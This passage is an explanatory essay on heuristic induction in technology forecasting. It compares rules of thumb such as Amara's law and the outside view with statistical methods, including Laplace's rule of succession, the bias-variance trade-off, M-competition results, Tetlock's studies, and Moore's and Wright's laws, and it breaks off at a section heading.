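# Heuristic induction: using rules of thumb to forecast new technologies

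## What heuristic induction is and how it differs from statistical inference

Heuristic induction is the practice of inferring a rule of thumb from past cases and applying it to a new case without an explicit probability model. A rule of thumb is a short generalisation from experience that people expect to hold usually but not always, such as "cost trends continue" or "projects take longer than planned". Forecasters rely on such rules most when a technology has little or no record of its own. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) gave two examples of forecasts with hardly any relevant statistics behind them, the date of a cure for leukaemia and the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. People trying to forecast the effects of transformative AI have the same problem today. A transformative technology is one that changes society on the scale of farming or industry.

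"Heuristic induction" has no settled technical definition, and the one above is only a working definition. Its last clause distinguishes heuristic induction from formal statistical inference, which uses data and a stated probability model to produce estimates with measured uncertainty. For example, someone who glances at a chart of ten years of prices and declares that the price will keep falling is doing heuristic induction, even if someone else reaches the same forecast statistically by fitting a curve to the same prices and computing an interval around it.

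### From old cases to a new forecast

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman tells a story from the 1970s that illustrates the method. He had put together a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox thought that about 40 percent had never finished. As far as he could recall, the rest had all taken between seven and ten years.

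The method starts with collecting cases, and Fox used the teams he happened to know about. The next step is to compress the cases into a rule. Fox compressed a handful of half-remembered projects into "seven to ten years, if they finish at all". With more cases and further compression, the rule becomes "projects take longer than planned". Compression discards a lot of information, including why each project ran late.

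The third step is to judge that the new case falls under the rule, which the team had failed to do. Fox knew about the other teams, yet a few minutes earlier his own estimate had been well within the optimistic consensus, because it had not occurred to him that his present project was of the same kind. When Kahneman asked how the team compared with the others, Fox put it below average, "but not by much". The last step is to apply the rule, usually with a loosely stated confidence, and conclude that the book will probably take far longer than two years. The team finished it eight years later. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method, which seems right because it is a single case.

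"Cost trends continue" involves the same steps, though they are easier to miss. Suppose the price of a component has fallen by a fifth every year for ten years. The rule is that it falls by a fifth a year, so after five more years it would be 0.8⁵, or about a third, of its present level. Forecasters call this trend extrapolation. They still have to judge that the next five years belong with the last ten, even though those years seem to be the next stretch of the same curve rather than a separate case.

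### Amara's law

A third rule, Amara's law, is more famous than either of these but much vaguer. It is named after Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. The law is that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It includes no dates, so it is unclear how long the short run is.

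Other versions give specific periods. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates Amara's remark to 1978 and also quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1965 repeated what he called a modern maxim that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. In his newspaper column *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Ridley says he thinks people expect too much of an innovation over the first ten years and too little over the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen.

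These two versions disagree about forecasts of what a technology will have achieved in seven years. On Licklider's version, such a forecast is probably too low, and on Ridley's it is probably too high. Some of the gap may arise because Licklider was talking about what can be done and Ridley about impact. Either version could in principle be proved wrong by comparing old, dated forecasts with what happened, but Amara's wording fits both versions and most other patterns. A technology that disappoints confirms the first half of the law, one that succeeds late confirms the second half, and if a technology has disappointed for thirty years, its admirers can always reply that the long run has not arrived.

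The examples people give for the law don't test it either. Ridley looks at steam locomotion, electricity, the internet and the human genome project, and finds early excitement, then a slump, then vindication, either complete or in progress. His list includes only technologies that succeeded or that he expects to succeed. It omits those that people overrated in both the short run and the long run, which would count against the law.

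Amara's law still has some value. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column by the economist Shane Greenstein, gives economic reasons to expect both errors. Early on, technologists overlook sources of friction such as procurement rules, compatibility checks, training and users' established routines. Later they overlook the cumulative effect of thousands of firms experimenting in parallel and building on one another's results. His main example is digital music. MP3 compression solved the engineering problem, but the market had no licences or payment models to go with it, and getting from Napster to streaming took about two decades and a chain of further inventions. Greenstein's account explains the direction of the errors but, like the law, gives no dates, and he says that the long-run effects of large language models cannot be forecast. Amara may not have wanted more from the law. Paul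 Saffo, who worked for him for over a decade, told Ridley that Amara considered it an observation "and thus a heuristic" rather than an actual law.

### Compiled hindsight

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who built programs that ran on rules of thumb, describes heuristics in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982) as "compiled hindsight", by which he means rules that would have got people to where they are now sooner if they had had them earlier. Lenat argues that these rules can help with new cases only if the world has some continuity.

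Lenat states this as an assumption about a function, Appropriateness(Action, Situation), which measures how well an action suits a situation. He assumes that the function is continuous in both variables and does not change with time. If so, an action that suited one situation will suit most very similar situations, and a rule that would have helped in the past is worth keeping for the future. Lenat was writing about rules for choosing actions, whereas a forecaster wants rules for choosing predictions, but the same argument applies. A prediction that would have been right for the old cases should be roughly right for cases close to them.

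Lenat does not claim that the assumption is true. He calls it a metaphor, and what he defends is the weaker claim that it is frequently useful to behave as though it were true. He also lists the conditions under which behaving that way goes wrong:

- Without observability, nobody can gather the data from which to form a rule or check one.
- Without continuity, the environment changes abruptly and the rule may never be valid.
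- Without stability, the changes are smooth but so fast that the rule goes stale before it has earned its keep.

Lenat thought observability was the tightest of these constraints in his day. It is also a tight constraint on technology forecasting, because people's expectations, unlike component prices, mostly go unrecorded. Unless someone wrote down what people expected of the telephone, for example, nobody can now establish whether they expected too much.

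Lenat's evidence comes largely from a program called AM, which explored elementary mathematics using a fixed set of heuristics. Of the first 200 concepts that AM defined, 125 counted as acceptable, meaning that mathematicians already had names for them and that AM found nontrivial conjectures about them. Of the next 300, only 29 did, because AM had moved away from finite set theory, the domain for which it was initially well equipped. When Lenat added one new heuristic drawn from the program's recent failures, the later hit rate rose from 9 to 11 percent, and he estimated that maintaining the original rate would take a few tens of such additions. AM is one program in one corner of mathematics, so it is thin support for a general theory of heuristics, but it clearly illustrates how rules become less useful as the situation changes.

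Lenat also gives simpler examples. Drawing a diagram is an excellent way to guess whether a conjecture in plane geometry is true. It is a terrible way in topology or real analysis, because people who sketch a function will almost certainly sketch a smooth one, and the conjecture may be about functions that are not smooth. "If an object is falling, catch it" is usually a good rule, but not when the object is a soldering iron. In each case, the experience that produced the rule doesn't show where the rule fails, and a forecaster with a new technology often has the same problem.

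### The outside view

A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups a new case, and an outcome's base rate is how often it occurred within that class. Fox's curriculum teams were a reference class, and their base rate of failure was about 40 percent.

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns outcomes in similar cases. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. One result is the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of overruns.

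Planners underestimate delays partly because small risks add up. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and so on. Suppose there are ten such risks, all independent, each with a 5 percent chance of occurring. The planner can reasonably dismiss each one, but the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ask how long similar projects usually take instead of listing the ways this one might fail.

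Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, applied this point to decisions in organisations. They argued that people treat each problem as unique, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because they take an inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. The outside view originally meant predicting a case from the results of similar past cases rather than from its own details. According to *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, people now also use the term for taking other reasoners' opinions into account and for looking at a problem from a third-person perspective. Some have proposed dropping the term.

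A forecaster may start from a base rate and then adjust for what is special about the case. Kahneman and Tversky say the size of the adjustment should depend on how predictable such cases are. They imagine an editor who has read a manuscript and thinks only one book in twenty has impressed him more. His forecast should usually fall between average sales and sales in the top 5 percent, though he will be tempted to predict the top 5 percent. If his impressions have never been related to sales, he should predict the average. In the simplest linear version, if the average book sells 10,000 copies, a book at the top 5 percent mark sells 50,000, and impressions correlate with sales at 0.2, the forecast should be 10,000 + 0.2 × 40,000 = 18,000 copies.

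A rule of thumb resembles an outside view, but a full outside view includes the spread of outcomes. "Projects take longer than planned" gives only the direction, so it cannot help anyone decide between adding two months and adding six years. Kahneman and Tversky also noticed that the choice of units matters. Development projects in different technologies look very different when a forecaster compares their costs, but much more alike when the forecaster compares their percentage overruns. Using percentages makes it possible to build a class where there seemed to be none, although it remains hard to decide which class a new technology belongs in.

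### The same question, put to a statistician

Suppose a ministry wants to know how late its new computer system will be, and it asks both a veteran official and a statistician.

The official relies on the projects she has come across and remembers, and she is more likely to remember a disaster than a project that finished three weeks late. The statistician decides which projects count before looking at how they turned out, then uses all of them or a random sample. If he cannot get a proper sample, he can at least state how the one he has might be biased.

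They also differ in what connects the old projects to the new one. The official relies on resemblance, as most people do. *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000) reviews 25 years of experiments showing that people do this in a fairly orderly way. In a 1975 study by Lance Rips, people who heard that every rabbit on an island had a new disease were more willing to extend it to dogs than to bears. In 1983, Richard Nisbett and colleagues told people about one obese member of an invented tribe and one sample of an invented substance that conducted electricity. People would not conclude much about the rest of the tribe, but they readily concluded that most or all of the substance conducted. So untrained reasoners have some sense of how much they can infer from one case, and they adjust it for how uniform they think the class is, but they don't state the adjustment. The statistician has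 to write down an assumption about how the projects are related, for example that the percentage overrun of every project, old or new, is an independent draw from a single distribution. That assumption may well be false, but because it is written down, a colleague can object to it.

The two methods also differ in how they express uncertainty. The official says that the system will be late, probably by a lot. The statistician gives an interval and the share of projects he expects to fall inside it. Fox's "seven to ten years" was the range of the cases he could remember, and unlike the statistician's interval, it came with no claim about how often a new case would fall outside it.

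The statistician can therefore test the method by holding back some of the old projects, forecasting them from the rest, and counting how often the interval contained the result. The official's rule can be tested in a similar way once somebody specifies what to measure and by what date. Until then, people mostly find examples that fit the rule after the event.

Heuristic induction differs most sharply from statistical inference in how its claims can be refuted. If only 10 of the next 20 projects run late, it is hard to say whether that refutes "projects usually run late", because nobody fixed what "usually" meant. If the claim had been that each project has an 80 percent chance of running late, independently of the others, the chance of 10 or fewer late projects out of 20 would be about 0.3 percent, and most people would give the claim up. A statistician can also rescue a model by adding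 a variable and refitting, but other people can see that the model has changed.

Heuristic induction and statistical inference overlap. Kahneman and Tversky point out that formal forecasts also involve intuitive judgment in the choice of variables, their weights and the starting values. Some cases fall between the two. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes reference class forecasting, which takes an outside view of a project by using the measured performance of comparable ones. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use it alongside their traditional methods. Reference class forecasting is formal inference when it uses good records and a stated model. Fox did something very similar from memory, which was heuristic induction by the working definition.

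### None out of twenty

An invented example shows how much the two methods share. Someone lists 20 past technologies and finds that none of them doubled the rate of economic growth within a decade. They then want to estimate the chance that the next technology will.

The rule-of-thumb answer is "probably not". A formal answer comes from the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, the chance that it occurs in the next case is

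(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With s = 0 and n = 20 this gives 1/22, or about 4.5 percent.

The figure depends on two assumptions as well as the data. The first is Laplace's starting assumption that, before anyone looks, the number of technologies with the effect, out of all 21 (the 20 old ones and the new one), is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 21. Each of these 22 possible totals therefore has a chance of 1/22. The second assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order and identity of the cases carry no information. For example, if exactly one of the 21 has the effect, it is equally likely to be any of them.

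If we then find that none of the 20 old technologies has the effect, two possibilities remain. Either none of the 21 has it, which had a chance of 1/22, or only the new one does, which had a chance of 1/22 × 1/21. The first is therefore 21 times as likely as the second, so the chance that the new technology has the effect is 1 in 22.

The figure depends on the assumptions. The Jeffreys prior, a different starting assumption that statisticians often use, gives about 2.4 percent. The length of the list matters more. With 5 technologies instead of 20, Laplace's rule gives 1/7, about 14 percent, and with 200 it gives about 0.5 percent. Yet the number of technologies is partly up to whoever draws up the list, who could count the steam pump, the locomotive and the steamship as three technologies or as one.

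Exchangeability is the most important assumption and also the most likely to fail. People usually ask whether a particular technology will double growth because something about it looks different, not because they picked it at random. Suppose the difference is real and that, if exactly one of the 21 technologies has the effect, the new one is ten times as likely to have it as any given old one. The new technology's share is then 10/30, or 1/3, instead of the 1/21 that exchangeability gave it. With that share, the same comparison raises the forecast from 4.5 percent to 25 percent, although the record has not changed.

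Like the 4.5 percent estimate, the answer "probably not" depends on the number of past cases and on exchangeability, or something close to it. Hardly anybody would say it as confidently after two technologies as after 20, and it would be odd to say it of a technology that seemed quite unlike the others. But a critic who doubts the 4.5 percent can find the assumption she rejects, replace it and recompute. With "probably not" there is nothing to recompute, and the argument tends to turn into a dispute over whether this time is different.

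The formula also guards against going from "probably not the next one" to "technologies don't do that", which is an easy mistake to make with the rule of thumb. On Laplace's assumptions, after 20 technologies in a row without the effect, the chance that none of the next 20 has it is 21/41. The chance that at least one does is therefore 20/41, or nearly half.

### Hume's problem

Both methods face a problem that David Hume described in the eighteenth century. Any inference from past to future relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past in the relevant respect. Logic alone cannot prove this assumption, because a pattern could stop tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has so far already relies on the assumption. Heit summarises Hume's conclusion as being that induction,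 unlike deduction, has no basis for establishing that a method for doing it is valid. Heit adds that psychologists can show that people generalise systematically, but that this does not justify induction logically.

Hume's problem applies to statistical inference as well as to heuristic induction. Exchangeability between old and new cases is a form of the assumption Hume attacked, that the future will resemble the past, and no number of old cases can establish it. Lenat relies on the same assumption when he supposes that appropriateness does not change with time. A statistician who defends a model by its record of good forecasts is making an induction about the model, just as someone who trusts a rule of thumb because it has always worked is making one about the rule. Some philosophers, including John Norton, reply that inductions are justified by facts about their particular subjects, not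 by a general principle. If so, how far a forecaster should trust "cost trends continue" depends on what is driving the costs down.

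## The case that simple rules forecast better than complex models

Some psychologists and forecasting researchers think that leaving out most of what people know about a case is often a strength of rules of thumb. Simple rules are quick and take little effort, but these researchers claim that a forecaster who uses less information can also be more accurate. They have a formula that explains how this could happen.

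### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a forecaster could rerun history many times, get a fresh set of past data from the same process each time, and apply one method to every set. The forecasts would differ from run to run. Bias is the gap between their average and the true underlying value. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual forecasts from their own average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. Then

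expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

This follows from writing the error as the sum of three gaps: between the outcome and the underlying value, between the underlying value and the average forecast, and between the average forecast and the one actually made. Squaring the sum gives the three terms above plus cross terms, which average out to zero as long as the noise in the outcome is unrelated to the past data. "Bias" is a statistical term here and doesn't mean that anyone reasoned badly.

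In an invented example, a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 2² + 1 = 5 before noise is added. A flexible model has no bias and a variance of 9, so its error is 9. The rule forecasts better even though only the model can represent the true pattern. The model has more quantities to estimate from the same few data, so it fits chance features of the sample along with that pattern.

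More data changes the result. If those scores come from 10 observations and both variances are inversely proportional to the number of observations, the two methods tie at 4.5 with 20 observations. With 90, the model's variance has fallen to 1, so it scores 1, while the rule still scores about 4.1 because more data cannot remove the 4 that comes from its bias.

### When ignoring information helps

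In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) use this formula to dispute the common belief that heuristics save effort but reduce accuracy. They argue that beyond some point more information or computation can make predictions worse, even when it requires no extra effort.

In one demonstration, they fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. More flexible curves matched the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A degree-2 curve predicted temperatures there better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could reproduce the true pattern.

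Their best-known rule is "take-the-best", a method for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more people. The user checks yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a university or a top-division football team, starting with the cue that has been right most often. The user stops at the first cue on which the cities differ and bases the answer on that cue alone. In a comparison across 20 sets of data, take-the-best required looking up 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for multiple regression, the standard statistical method. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted new ones better. In *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, Collins more cautiously calls the result either a win or a draw for take-the-best, depending on the exact specification. Even a draw would be impressive, because take-the-best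 uses so much less information.

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, give a business example from a test by Wübben and Wangenheim. Retailers want to know which past customers are still active. Experienced managers often use a "hiatus rule", which counts customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for, say, nine months. Wübben and Wangenheim compared this rule with a complex probability model of how often customers buy and when they stop buying. They fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases and checked both methods against the next 40 weeks. The hiatus rule was right for 83 percent of clothing customers, compared with 75 percent for the model. For airline customers, the rule was right for 77 percent and the model for 74 percent. Both were right for 77 percent of music customers.

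The managers' method is close to heuristic induction. They chose the cutoff themselves, and their years of experience in the trade may explain the rule's accuracy. The rule needed little from the 40 weeks of data partly because the cutoff already reflected much of what they had learned from past outcomes.

Gigerenzer and Brighton say that a simple rule is better only when it fits its environment. They expect simple rules to do well when data are scarce and noisy. Take-the-best in particular gains from ignoring how cues depend on one another, because estimating those dependencies from a small sample adds variance.

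It can be hard to tell in advance whether a rule fits. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best, in two artificial environments, with a variant that re-evaluates each cue in light of the cues before it. In the first environment, the cues were unrelated to each other, and take-the-best lost even though earlier mathematical work had shown it would have no bias there. It won in the second. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both cases, so someone looking only for an unbiased rule would have expected the wrong winner in the first environment.

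Brighton and Gigerenzer cite a theorem that any two forecasting methods are equally accurate when averaged over all possible problems. So the claim that simple rules forecast better can only be about the problems people actually face, and testing it means trying rival methods on many of those problems.

### What the comparisons found

In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave usable figures, the complex methods had errors 27 percent larger on average. Green and Armstrong had repeatedly asked for evidence favoring complex methods, and they concluded that anyone who wants to use one should have to show that it beats a good simple method.

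They admit that the 27 percent is crude, that the papers define simplicity in different ways, and that their search was not comprehensive. There are two further reasons for caution. The count of 81 includes ties, in which complexity neither improved accuracy nor reduced it. And the 27 percent is an average over complex methods that vary widely in quality, so we can learn little from it about how the best of them would do.

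Their definition of "simple" matters even more for heuristic induction. They call a method simple if the people who use the forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. A model that gives equal weight to 27 causes of election results counts as simple. So does exponential smoothing, which forecasts a series from an average of its past values, with more weight on recent ones. Most of the methods that won in their review are therefore simple formal methods with exact instructions. Someone who says "cost trends continue" without specifying the rate or the period hasn't used any of them.

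Many of the figures come from the M competitions, forecasting contests organised by Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues. The organisers hide the latest part of many data series, entrants forecast it from the earlier part, and the organisers measure the errors. The first competition, published in 1982, used 1,001 series. The simplest suitable methods were exponential smoothing and a "no-change" forecast, which assumes that the latest value, adjusted for the season, will persist. Green and Armstrong calculated that the percentage errors of these methods were on average 34 percent smaller than those of 16 more complex methods. In the second competition, published in 1993, simple methods had a 27 percent advantage over seven rivals, including five expert forecasters who had extra information about causes.

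In the third contest, published in 2000 and covering 3,003 series, the advantage was barely 1 percent. Green and Armstrong think entrants had learnt from the earlier contests, so more of them submitted versions of simple methods and fewer submitted the complex ones that had failed badly. That may be right, but a gap of 1 percent is weak support for the claim that complexity harms accuracy. Neural networks were still doing poorly. In a later contest, where entrants forecast 111 monthly series or a subset of 11, the typical neural network was 4 percent less accurate than a no-change forecast.

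The next two competitions came after Green and Armstrong's review, and their results partly contradicted it. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series. The winning entry combined exponential smoothing with a neural network and was nearly 10 percent more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, an average of simple smoothing methods. Yet every entry that relied on machine learning alone lost to that benchmark. M5, in 2020, used about 42,000 series of Walmart sales, and machine learning won. The best entry beat the best simple benchmark, again exponential smoothing, by about 22 percent, but over 90 percent of the more than 5,000 teams failed to beat that benchmark. A very good team could win by a wide margin with a complex method, but a team with no special skill would probably have done better with smoothing.

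General time-series models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, have weakened the claim further. Their developers train them once on a huge collection of series from many fields, and users can then apply them to a new series without further fitting. On public benchmarks, versions released in 2025 were on average more accurate than the standard statistical methods, including smoothing. These results call for some caution, because it is hard to make sure that the training collection contained no test series or close relatives of them. Still, it is out of date to say that nobody has found a complex method that reliably beats simple ones.

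The error formula is consistent with these results. A flexible model has high variance when it is trained only on one short series. In M5 the entrants could train a single model on thousands of related series, and a general time-series model learns from far more data than that. With so much relevant data, both kinds of model have low variance, and their flexibility improves their forecasts. The later contests show that simple methods do not always beat complex ones, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that simple methods tend to win when relevant data are few.

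### Written rules for choosing an extrapolation

Simple methods can disagree, so forecasters need a way to choose among them. Armstrong (1999), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, recommends rule-based forecasting, which selects and weights several extrapolations using written rules based on knowledge of the field.

Suppose a pollutant stands at 100 units and has been rising. A trend extrapolation gives 130 units in five years, and a no-change forecast gives 100. Weighting them equally gives 115. Now suppose that, under one of the written rules, the trend gets only a fifth of the weight when experts expect the forces at work to push the other way. If a new law is about to restrict emissions, that rule applies, and the forecast becomes 0.2 × 130 + 0.8 × 100 = 106.

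The rule about the law is still a rule of thumb, but its condition and weight are written down, so another forecaster can apply it to 500 old series and count the errors. Writing them down removes much of the vagueness that makes a rule like Amara's law so hard to test.

Armstrong lists improved accuracy and protection against large errors among the advantages of rule-based forecasting, and added complexity and cost among its drawbacks. It was also one of the three simple methods that had a slight advantage in the third M competition. The method addresses weaknesses that Armstrong sees in plain extrapolation, which ignores knowledge of the field, goes wrong at discontinuities, and is especially risky when a trend runs against what informed people expect. However, the rules can correct for a discontinuity only if someone suspects that it is coming.

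### Experts against crude extrapolation

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarises the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tests of experts' forecasts from 1987 to 2003. All the experts did worse than simple procedures, including one that just extrapolated the recent trend in each case, and many did worse than chance. Tetlock scored them on calibration (whether events they called 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time) and discrimination (whether they gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't).

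This is probably the most striking result in favour of crude rules, and Kokotajlo takes it as strong evidence for the outside view. However, the formal statistical models in the same study also did significantly better than all of the humans, so the result supports formal statistical inference at least as strongly. It mainly shows that unaided expert judgement was poor.

Tetlock's study doesn't support every kind of simple rule. He divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and extend it confidently into new areas, and "foxes", who know many small things and doubt grand schemes. The hedgehogs scored worst. A person who applies "people always overestimate new technology" to every invention is behaving like a hedgehog, however simple the rule. The extrapolations in Tetlock's study instead continued each case's own recent record.

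Tetlock's later work tested whether people can learn to forecast better. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions. Most concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

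The project's researchers ran a randomised trial in which some volunteers received about an hour of training and others received none. The training covered comparison classes (the project's name for reference classes), base rates, averaging several estimates, and common biases. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so a lower score is better. Trained forecasters did better in all four years, by 6 to 11 percent according to the researchers.

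That is a useful gain for an hour's work, but it isn't large. On the project's version of the score, someone who always says "80 percent" and is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.32. Cutting that by a tenth gives 0.288, roughly the score of someone who always says "83 percent" and is right 83 percent of the time.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from comparison classes, because the project randomly assigned forecasters to the whole training package and not to its separate parts. When trained forecasters noted which principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. But the forecasters chose when to use them, perhaps on questions where a good class was easy to find. Trained forecasters also made more forecasts per question, so some of their advantage may have come from updating as news arrived, though Kokotajlo reports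 that the training seems to have had a direct effect as well.

Like Kahneman and Tversky, Tetlock advises people to adjust the base rate for the details of the case and not to stop there.

### From many series to one technology

Forecasters should arguably rely on simple rules most when a technology is new, because there is little data on it and flexible models do worst when data is scarce. This is a natural reply to the objection that a transformative technology is too strange for rules of thumb, and it is a good argument if the error formula is all that matters.

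This argument holds only if the rule's bias is modest. In the invented example the bias was 2. If it had been 3, the rule's score would have been 3² + 1 = 10, worse than the flexible model's 9. The two scores are equal when the bias is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. So the forecaster needs some idea of how large the bias is, and can't get that just from knowing that data are scarce.

The organisers of a forecasting competition can measure how far "no change" or "same trend" usually misses, because they have thousands of similar series, most of which carry on roughly as before. Forecasters of an unprecedented technology have no such collection. They can't check how far "economic growth continues at its usual rate" tends to miss after the arrival of machines that do most human work, because that has never happened.

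The formula also assumes that the same process produces the past data and the outcome. If a technology changes that process, the old data contain no sign of the change, and the argument for simple rules fails. But the flexible model also loses its guarantee of zero bias and keeps its high variance, so this failure is not a reason to prefer complex models. A causal model might do better if its assumptions about the new process are right, but we cannot learn from the contests whether they are.

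Green and Armstrong think simple methods are well suited to unusual events, and they have some evidence about new things. In one study, forecasts of new products' sales based on the sales of similar products had errors 43 percent smaller than those of three established complex models. In another, on the public's take-up of two new government programmes, experts who proposed and discussed analogies cut the error by as much as 54 percent compared with unaided judgement. In a third, on television audiences for sporting events, averaging the audiences of the five most similar of 34 earlier programmes worked well, and better than using one or three.

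These results bear more directly on technology than most of the M competitions do. But each new case could be compared with earlier products, programmes or broadcasts of the same kind. The television study suggests that forecasts are less accurate when there are few analogies, and people who forecast transformative technology usually have only a few, such as farming and industry. Green and Armstrong also describe a study of demand for a new form of transport. Some people visited a clinic, sat in a prototype and watched a film about it, while others received two pages by post, and both groups expressed similar intentions to buy. The extra information apparently made little difference to their answers, but the comparison doesn't show whether either group predicted its own behaviour correctly.

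Direct evidence is scarce. Rauch, Loock and Güttel (2022) write in *Introduction to the special issue on heuristics* that "surprisingly little research" connects the scholarly debate about heuristics with technological forecasting.

Forecasting tournaments also provide limited evidence about long-range forecasts. Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions resolved within a year, and Kokotajlo says that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to about two years ahead but much less so at five, ten or twenty. He concedes that the project's results do not directly show whether reference classes help with forecasts about advanced AI, but he thinks its methods are general ways of finding the truth, since people who were accurate on some questions tended to be accurate on quite different ones. That seems a reasonable guess, and forecasting tournaments on AI now provide some evidence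 of their own. But the project's forecasters also got their scores while they could still learn from them, whereas someone who uses a rule of thumb to forecast the economy of 2050 will not find out how well it worked until then.

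## The case for turning rules of thumb into tested statistical models

A forecaster can test a rule of thumb on old records, as the M competitions did with their methods, without waiting until 2050 to see how well it works. To be tested, the rule must give a definite forecast for each case. "Cost trends continue" doesn't specify how many past years make up the trend, or whether the trend continues from the latest price or from a line drawn through all the prices. J. Doyne Farmer, who studies complex systems at Oxford, and several colleagues settle such questions by writing the rule as a statistical model, which they then test on as many technologies as they can find. This gives them an estimate of how large the rule's errors are likely to be.

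### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more generally for the claim that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. If y is the cost of one unit after inflation and t is the time in years, then

y = B e^(−rt),

where B is the starting cost and r is the rate of decline. With r = 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5 percent a year and halves roughly every seven years. The rate varies enormously between technologies. It is about 0.50 for transistors and 0.02 for milk.

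Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of making aeroplanes, and it relates cost to experience instead of time. If x is the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced, then

y = B x^(−w).

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), a drop of about 20 percent when w = 0.32. People usually attribute this drop to learning by doing.

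If costs fall only with time, as in Moore's law, a government that pays factories to double their output doesn't change how fast they fall. If Wright's law is right and experience causes the savings, the subsidy makes the technology cheaper sooner.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four rivals on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data before some past date and then forecasting the years after it. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. The researchers' fitted error curve implies that a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 at ten years and nearly 3 at twenty.

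One rival model, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, combined the two laws. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on new data, so the researchers dropped it from the comparison. A second combined model also did relatively badly at long horizons, and they attributed this to its extra parameter. This is the variance problem again, since a short cost record has too little data to separate the effects of time and experience.

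The two laws forecast almost equally well, even though their implications are very different. In 1979, Devendra Sahal explained how this could happen. If total production grows exponentially at a rate g, the date determines how much experience has accumulated, and Moore's law turns into Wright's law with w = r/g. For example, if costs fall at a rate of 0.10 and total production grows at 0.30, then w = 1/3 and each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 21 percent. Nagy and colleagues measured w, r and g separately for each technology and found that w was very close to r/g.

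The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. If the growth of total production in the example suddenly rose from 0.30 to 0.60, Wright's law would put the cost after ten years at 14 percent of its starting level, and Moore's law would put it at 37 percent. Nagy and colleagues said they had too few such cases in their database to determine which law is right. So a rule can pass a test on 62 technologies without the test showing why it works, or whether it would still work if the conditions that all 62 shared changed.

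Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with a different statistical model. They gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew the industry's future production, but it still only slightly outperformed Moore's law. Part of the reason is that a boom or slump in one year hardly changes cumulative production. For primary aluminium, for instance, yearly growth in production had a standard deviation of about 0.26, while growth in cumulative production had one of only 0.04. When cumulative production grows this steadily, nobody can estimate its separate effect precisely.

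Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is just as good as Wright's law for forecasting business as usual, and more convenient. They would use Wright's law to forecast the effects of a policy, provided that experience causes costs to fall. The causation could also run the other way, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

These laws have worked less well for measures other than unit costs. *Technological knowledge progress* (2023) applied the same family of laws to technological knowledge in 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017, with mixed results. Some of the laws implied that progress would double in about five years, while Wright's law implied long delays.

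### Farmer and Lafond's test

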